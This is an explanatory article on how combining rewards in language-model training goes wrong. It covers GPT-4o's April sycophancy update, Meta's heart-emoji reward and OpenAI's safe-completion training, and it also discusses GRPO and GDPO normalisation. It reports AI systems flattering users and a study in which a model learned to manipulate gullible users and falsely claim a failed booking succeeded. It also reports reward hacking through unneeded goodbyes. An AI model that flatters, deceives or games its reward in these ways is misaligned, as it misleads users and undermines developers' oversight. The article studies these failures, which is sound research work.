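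The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

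A few days earlier, in a shorter post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI also said there that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models. So it may have been using this feedback before April, even though this particular reward was new.

Neither post identifies the primary reward or gives the weights or formula used to combine the rewards. OpenAI also published no ablations, which are repeat training runs with one component removed. An ablation without the thumbs reward would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from it. The explanation of the cause is therefore OpenAI's own, and OpenAI called it an early assessment.

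### How a third reward can change the winner

The mechanism is easy to reproduce in a weighted sum, here with invented scores. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a business and asks the model for feedback. The plan has a serious flaw. The model produces a frank answer that leads with the flaw, a tactful one that offers some encouragement before mentioning it, and a flattering one that calls the plan brilliant. At first, the reward is 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety. The developer then adds 0.3 × user approval without changing the old weights.

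| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | User approval | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.830** | 0.890 |
| Tactful | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.795 | 0.915 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.660 | **0.930** |

The flattering answer goes from last place to first, although both original judges still rate it the worst of the three. Compared with the frank answer, it loses 0.17 on the old rewards and gains 0.21 on the new one. The new judge decides the result despite its smaller weight, because its scores vary most.

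A smaller weight on user approval would have been harmless here, and perhaps useful. The frank answer scores highest at any weight below 0.175, the tactful answer between 0.175 and 0.27, and the flattering answer only above 0.27.

In the same example, two changes can pass separate tests but fail together. With a weight of 0.25 on user approval, the tactful answer wins, 0.895 to 0.885. If memory then lets the flattering answer mention the user's childhood dream of owning a shop, and this raises its approval score to 1.0, its total rises to 0.91 and it wins. With memory but no reward for user approval, the frank answer would still have won.

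An AND rule or a product rule would not have helped. The flattering answer wins under both, because user approval is the lowest score for each of the other two answers and reduces their combined scores. With a gate that counts user approval only when helpfulness is at least 0.7, the flattering answer stays at 0.66 and the tactful one wins.

### What the tests showed

Before release, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to release the update based on the users' response,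 and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B tests could not provide an independent check on the new reward. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses, and how much people used the product. A model that had learned to please users would do well on the ratings and choices for the same reason it earned a high reward in training. Meta's check on Llama 2-Chat was more independent because it used a reward model trained on different data.

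According to a New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, and the favourite in A/B tests was known internally as HH. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned against HH, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, which is a stronger objection than the one OpenAI described.

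The finding about daily return visits also complicates OpenAI's first explanation, that the fault lay in short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which should help if that explanation is right, but people may also return more often to a chatbot that flatters them. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that devoted users were protesting, partly because they found its replacement cold. They were using later versions than the one OpenAI had withdrawn, so this is only weak evidence about the April update.

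OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. These changes concern how OpenAI checks a finished model. OpenAI used the two posts to promise changes to training only in general terms, saying it would refine its techniques and revise how it uses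 feedback.

### Learning which users to flatter

GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to notice because many users saw it. Six months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had described experiments in which a model trained on user feedback learned to treat a small group of users badly and everyone else well, which is harder to notice.

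The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the Llama model talked to the simulated users, the users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

Williams and colleagues built four settings where a harmful response could earn a good rating. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and liked responses that encouraged them. In another, the policy had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. The other two involved advice about risky decisions and questions about politics.

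When every simulated user rewarded harmful responses, the policy learned to give them within a few rounds. For example, the booking assistant learned to claim it had made the booking, because users rated it lower for admitting an error.

Not all real therapy users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of their simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their destructive plans while giving the rest appropriate advice.

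The small share of gullible users offers little protection because the policy can win approval from both groups. Only the user judges each conversation, and the conversation often shows which group that user belongs to, so the policy can treat the groups differently. The result held even when the background text left out explicit hints of gullibility.

Good behaviour elsewhere can hide the harm, as it can with Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total. Adding a second judge that could veto training examples reduced the harm in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

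The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often feedback from real users would produce it. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, and they describe one of the settings, advice about risky decisions, as unrealistic. They did find similar behaviour in another model family, Google's Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

### Mixing users' reactions with other rewards

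Williams and colleagues mostly trained on user feedback alone, whereas OpenAI mixed it with other rewards. The closest published experiment to OpenAI's approach comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

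Only about one response in 1,000 gets a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would get one, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

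| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness's share of total weight | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness lost influence although its weight never changed, which OpenAI believes also happened to its primary reward. The mechanism differed slightly from the one in the business example. Meta scored each prompt with only one of the three reward models, so the objectives competed for the policy's limited training instead of over each answer. Safety scores also fell. Han and colleagues say the 28% gain maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. The gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses.

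The responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The policy also learned to hack the reward. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, and it said goodbye repeatedly to one user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

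These results cover tone and farewells, but don't show whether the model agreed more often with people who were wrong. The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals, and both flaws could encourage such agreement. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a gate that counts hearts only if the helpfulness score is high. They expect this would still allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation.

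### How much people reward agreement

People do not always prefer sycophantic responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between responses. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses from competing models, voters preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

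When users made invalid moral claims, however, the gap in Chatbot Arena widened from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. The effect of adding people's approval as a reward therefore depends on who gives it and on the topic. The study measured preferences in the data without training models on them, so it doesn't show how strongly a trained model would adopt those preferences.

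Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. They gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. The profiles described invented people, so the figures don't measure what happens in ordinary use.

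Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference for agreement causes training to make a model agree more. They collected questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

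Their theory also shows why a small shift in the balance of rewards can have a large effect. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(difference in reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Take the frank and flattering answers about the business plan, and suppose that the starting model gives each of them half the time. With β = 0.05, the old rewards, which favour the frank answer by 0.17, would cut flattery to about 3%. The new total favours the flattering answer by only 0.04, but this is enough to raise flattery to about 69%.

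### Adding a judge for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the two-answer example, this penalty is 0.04, which brings flattery back down to 50%. To restore the 3% rate of flattery seen under the old rewards, a developer would need a penalty of 0.21, the full advantage that user approval had given the flattering answer.

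Such a penalty needs another judge to detect agreement. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer accepts a question's premise without comment, and Shapira and colleagues warn that the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, than when independent raters do the rating, because people who ask a question may believe its mistaken premise.

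They see this as an argument for feedback from written rules or AI systems, but AI judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded answers for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For each of 20 values, they trained a small model with GRPO on instructions that emphasised the value and, separately, on instructions that emphasised its opposite. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by an average of 3 percentage points. They had picked these values because they expected this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

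When OpenAI trained GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, it added a judge that scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early trials with users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, so these figures don't show how sycophantic the withdrawn version had been.

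## GPT-5: multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score

Besides adding a judge for sycophancy, OpenAI changed how it combined the helpfulness and safety scores when it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. The new method, safe-completion training, multiplies the two scores. It also broadens what the helpfulness judge counts as help, which may matter as much as the multiplication.

### The refusal training it replaced

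Earlier ChatGPT models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the request looked. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI's paper on the new method, illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests to o3, an earlier reasoning model. Both asked for the same figures on the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the compound.

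Yuan and colleagues class the second request as malicious. Researchers call the first dual-use because the user's purpose is unclear and the same information could be used for a licensed display or an attack. Dual-use requests are common in biology and cybersecurity. A model that can only comply or refuse will either help some people who mean harm or turn away students and professionals.

Refusal training also gave the model little reason to refuse well, because it rewarded a refusal for being correct, not for being useful.

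### Teaching three kinds of response

Safe-completion training begins with examples of how to respond to safety-related prompts. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, with a written policy on which answers are unsafe. OpenAI adds the policy to the prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the original prompt, without the policy, so the model has to learn what the policy contains.

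OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o3. In that version the reasoning model had to choose between complying and refusing. For safe-completion training, it chooses one of three responses:

- A direct answer, if the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it.
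- A refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and offers alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

GPT-5 declined to give any figures in its reply to the firework question. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new policy prohibits answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should still refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

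### How the product works

In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score the final answer, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. An answer that fully complies with the policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline violations fall in between. Because the written policy determines what scores zero, s has the meaningful zero that a product rule needs.

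The safety score s determines how much extra helpfulness adds to the reward. Raising the helpfulness score h by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward when s is 1, 0.04 when s is 0.4, and nothing when s is 0. In a weighted sum, it would add the same amount at any safety score, so a policy could increase its reward by making a dangerous answer more detailed. With the product, all fully unsafe answers get zero reward, whether they contain a working plan or nonsense.

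If every answer sampled for a prompt is fully unsafe, all the rewards are zero, so training does not favor the less dangerous answers. Meta's switch for Llama 2-Chat would still have given a slightly safer answer a slightly higher reward. Teaching the model the three responses first should make this problem less common, because the model can already produce safe answers when reinforcement learning begins.

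Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, and a shorter post, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, calls the safety part of the reward a constraint. However, multiplying the scores allows a gain in helpfulness to outweigh a loss in safety. An answer with h = 0.7 and s = 1 receives a reward of 0.70. If added detail raises h to 0.9 and lowers s to 0.8, the reward rises to 0.72, even though the answer is now a borderline violation. The incentive is strongest when the safe answer is unhelpful. If its helpfulness is only 0.2, a version that is twice as helpful receives a higher reward as long as its safety score stays above 0.5.

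A penalty can enforce safety more strictly. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses

reward = helpfulness − C × u

where u is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, any C above 1 ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. As C grows without limit, the best policy under this rule matches the solution to Safe RLHF's constrained problem, given mild assumptions. But all unsafe answers pay the same penalty, so the more helpful of two unsafe answers always scores higher. The product avoids this for severe violations, and it has no C to tune.

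### Changing what counts as help

For some requests, no answer can be safe and also do what the user asked. If helpfulness meant only fulfilling the request, a dangerous answer and a refusal would both score zero when the two scores were multiplied, the first because it is unsafe and the second because it is unhelpful. Training would then not favour the refusal.

OpenAI solves this by crediting indirect help. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for instance by suggesting relevant safe alternatives or giving clear reasons for refusing. The table applies both definitions to the firework question, using invented scores.

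| Answer | Safety | Direct help | Direct or indirect help | Reward, direct help only | Reward, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rough design with a few figures | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.24** | 0.24 |
| Explained refusal with alternatives | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | **0.70** |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only direct help counts, the rough design scores highest, although it partly violates the policy. Once indirect help also counts, the explained refusal scores highest by a wide margin. The formula and the safety scores are the same in both cases, but only the broader definition of help allows a joint success, meaning an answer that satisfies both judges.

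The bare refusal gets zero reward under either definition, as do the exact figures. This discourages the evasive refusals that Anthropic's assistant learned in 2022.

The new definition removes the conflict from the reward, but some users still face it. A licensed technician who needs the figures does not get them, even though the answer without them scores 0.7 for helpfulness. The definition can also reward unnecessary redirection. Suppose a chemistry question is harmless, but the safety judge mistakenly gives a full answer only 0.7. Even if that answer is perfectly helpful, its reward is 0.7, while a redirection with h = 0.8 and s = 1 receives 0.8. OpenAI's tests show little sign of this problem. In its controlled comparison, safe-completion training slightly raised helpfulness on harmless prompts.

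### OpenAI's evidence

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a training setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and differed only in safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every prompt four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and marked each answer safe or unsafe. It also rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the reported helpfulness averages cover only the safe answers.

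In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three prompt types, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The gain on malicious prompts is hard to attribute to the new method, because it did not appear in the controlled pair. In that pair, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. They suggest that the method works especially well for stronger models such as GPT-5, but GPT-5's other improvements could also explain the gain.

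In the controlled pair, helpfulness also rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on the four-point scale. Much of this rise follows from the grading scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal score 3. A model that replaces bare refusals with explained ones will therefore gain a point or two. The result confirms that the model learned the behaviour OpenAI rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that users got more of what they needed.

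Yuan and colleagues also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two controlled models differed in the same direction, which fits a safety score that penalizes severe violations more than borderline ones. On these prompts, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

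Human reviewers provided a more independent check. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the answers from each pair of models without knowing which model had written which answer. They did not see OpenAI's policy and judged safety by their own standards.

| Pair | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 0.87 | 0.30 |
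| Controlled | Safe-completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Production | Refusal (o3) | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Production | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safe-completion training also reduced the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. When reviewers had to weigh safety and helpfulness together, they usually preferred the safe-completion model. These results support the claim about helpfulness better than the model's ratings do, because the reviewers chose between whole answers and did not use a scale that awarded points for alternatives.

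### Did the multiplication matter?

The controlled experiment compared the whole safe-completion method with the whole refusal method. The two models learned from different examples and different rewards, and only one was rewarded for indirect help. The comparison is good evidence for the safe-completion method as a whole, but it can't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed.

In the firework example, other rules also select the explained refusal once indirect help counts. An equal-weight sum gives it 1.70 and each of the other answers 1.00. A gate that requires a safety score of at least 0.9 selects it too. To isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, OpenAI would have to keep the examples, policy and judges fixed and change only the formula. Yuan and colleagues don't report that experiment, or one that keeps the multiplication but removes the credit for indirect help.

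Their reliance on model graders is another weakness. If the safety judge used in training and the grader used in testing make the same mistake, both will rate a policy that exploits it as safe. The human reviewers reduce this concern for illicit behaviour, the only topic they covered, but they may have missed dangers that only a specialist would recognise.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI found that the non-reasoning version of GPT-5 did significantly better at launch than GPT-4o on requests about violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, and credited safe-completion training for the improvement. The model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's researchers judged its failures on the latter to be of low severity. Dual-use requests mostly concern illicit behaviour, so the method helped where Yuan and colleagues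 would have expected.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes an outside assessment by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions with OpenAI's separate content filters turned off. The models regularly steered dual-use questions towards safer answers, as GPT-5.4 had done, and met high-risk requests with brief, general guidance instead of practical help. SecureBio also found blind spots on dual-use topics. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could bypass the safeguards.

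Safe completions also make a model's knowledge harder to measure. On one biology test, OpenAI found that some answers were refusals or safe completions that did not fully address the question. To avoid underestimating the models' abilities, it also calculated the score with all of these answers counted as correct.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI made "safe completion rate" its main measure on difficult safety prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as the rate at which the model's responses and actions avoid what OpenAI's policies disallow. A bare refusal would pass, so the rate does not measure helpfulness. OpenAI assesses helpfulness separately on legitimate requests, and reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures. The card's section on safe completions gives no reward formula, so these results don't show whether OpenAI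 still multiplies the scores.

Astra's training also gives the user's identity more weight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This could protect against people who hide their purpose, but a wrongly flagged researcher would get less help.

### What outside tests found

An early test suggested that GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o on mental health. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent both models the same 120 prompts. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the prompts covered self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Futurism reported that 63 of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o had refused to write.

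Chance could account for the gap, which is about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 if the responses are treated as independent. The product rule is another possible cause. It gives little reward for a bare refusal, so if the safety judge gives a harmful story a high score, writing the story is rewarded more than declining. The test cannot identify the cause because it compared finished models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an update on 3 October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

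*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that work with images as well as text. The GPT-5 family gave safe completions more often than the others, but only 7.9% of the time on average. The smallest version, GPT-5-Nano, had the highest rate, 12.9%, but was the least consistent when the researchers altered the inputs. The paper concludes that larger models still mostly comply or refuse.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed outside test. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on 115 sets of prompts, each presenting the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. Following OpenAI's paper, they multiplied helpfulness by safety, with safety scored as either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56 out of 1, but this measure favours models trained on a similar reward, and GPT-5.4 had also generated the prompts. Another model graded the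 responses, and Uppaal and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

GPT-5.4 was about as safe on average as Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller Meta model, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of a task.

The results are also relevant to OpenAI's choice of responses. Across all the models, 58% of high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. General information can still reveal a weak point or explain how an attack works. The figures don't prove that making an answer more general makes it more dangerous, because models may have given general answers to the riskiest prompts. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it, only 19% of answers were unsafe. This supports giving credit for safe alternatives over relying on vaguer versions of the original answer.

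Uppaal and colleagues then took the ambiguous prompts that had led to unsafe answers and asked each model how it ought to respond to them. GPT-5.4 often replied that it should limit its answer or refuse, even though it had originally given unsafe detail. Across five wordings of the same ambiguous prompt, the gap between its best and worst scores averaged 0.27, but only 0.08 among safe answers. Most of the variation therefore came from switching between safe and unsafe answers, so rewording a request could still change the outcome, as it had with o3.

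## What happens inside the training update when rewards conflict

A combination rule like OpenAI's, which multiplies the judges' scores, gives each answer one reward. Before training on that reward, GRPO compares it with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt, which can erase differences between the judges' verdicts. Researchers have therefore tried combining the verdicts later. Some add them after the comparison, some discard answers that divide the judges, and some adjust the changes that each reward would make to the model.

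### How GRPO loses information

*GDPO*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, demonstrates the loss with two answers to one question and two judges that each give 0 or 1. Suppose the first answer satisfies neither judge. If the second satisfies one judge, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second satisfies both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Satisfying both judges teaches the policy no more than satisfying one. (NVIDIA uses the sample standard deviation here. The version used in the medicine example would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

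The problem also occurs with graded rewards, not only yes-or-no ones. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training image-captioning models, proves that if the other answers in a group stay fixed, an answer's GRPO advantage depends only on its total score. Any two sets of scores with the same total therefore have the same effect on training.

Adding opposed rewards can also magnify noise, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains. When one reward tends to rise as the other falls, the totals are close together, and GRPO divides by their small standard deviation. In the medicine example, the standard deviation was 0.29 for usefulness and 0.25 for caution, but only 0.04 for their sum. GRPO therefore turned A's small lead over B into a large gap between their advantages. If the caution judge had scored A 0.1 lower, C would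 have won instead.

### Standardising each reward separately

NVIDIA's alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

An answer that satisfies one judge gets an advantage of +0.71 when the answer it is compared with satisfies neither. If it satisfies both judges, it gets +0.71 from each, or +1.41 in total. A developer who wants to weight the rewards differently applies the weights to the separate advantages.

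The last step standardises the sums again, this time across the whole batch of prompts:

final advantage = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. It divides every answer's sum by the same number, so satisfying both judges still counts twice as much as satisfying one. Without this step, some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge.

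The table applies GDPO to the medicine example, before the batch-wide step. The sums are rounded after adding.

| Answer | GRPO advantage | Usefulness advantage | Caution advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.51 | +1.49 | −1.43 | +0.05 |
| B | −0.90 | +0.09 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| C | +0.30 | −0.26 | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| D | −0.90 | −1.31 | +1.33 | +0.02 |

B and D no longer tie, and small differences in the total no longer produce large advantages. But all four sums are close to zero, because each answer loses on one judge about as much as it gains on the other. If two rewards are exactly opposed, the sums are exactly zero. This happens even in a case that NVIDIA uses to illustrate GDPO's benefits, in which two answers satisfy only one judge and a third satisfies only the other. The separate advantages are nonzero, as NVIDIA claims in its paper, but they cancel for all three answers.

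Standardising each reward also changes how much it counts. If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets a correctness advantage of +3.87, and if one of the 16 is too long, it gets a length advantage of −3.87. A length limit that the policy nearly always meets can therefore affect training as strongly as a rare correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of failed training runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a baseline that counted secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. It attributes this mainly to dilution of the correctness signal, although one of the four also ran out of memory.

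The same feature is a safety concern. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, points out that GDPO treats safety as one reward among several, so a conversation with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage. With five rewards, for example, a safety advantage of −2 and four others of +0.7 add up to +0.8.

### What NVIDIA's tests found

NVIDIA first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward measured whether the model called the right tool with the right inputs, and the other whether its output followed the required format. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are averages over five runs:

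| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third method would also have distinguished the pairs in the two-answer example, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Its failure on format shows that preserving the distinction isn't enough. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. This imbalance may have contributed to the failure, but ordinary GRPO learned the format despite it. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

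The rewards conflicted more directly in the mathematics test. NVIDIA trained three models on competition problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but further under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

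On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model originally solved 29.8% of problems. It solved 23.1% after GRPO training and 29.4% after GDPO training. GDPO roughly preserved accuracy while cutting the share of over-length answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

A natural response to the early fall in correctness is to give length less weight. When NVIDIA tried this with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

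NVIDIA then replaced the length reward with a gate that paid for brevity only if the answer was correct. Before this change, a short wrong answer earned one point, the same as a long correct one. Afterwards, the short wrong answer earned nothing, while a short correct answer still earned two points. The AIME results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
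| GRPO, brevity always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, brevity always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, GDPO made the model more accurate than before training. More answers exceeded the limit than without the gate, but far fewer than before training. The gate also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of over-length answers. Adding the gate raised accuracy most on AIME. On NVIDIA's four other mathematics tests, it changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 percentage points.

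Ye and colleagues used a similar gate for image captions, counting the score for language quality only if the caption's length fell within a set range relative to a reference caption. An upper limit alone wouldn't be enough, because a model can mention more of an image by writing a longer caption or avoid mistakes by writing a shorter one.

### Discarding answers that divide the judges

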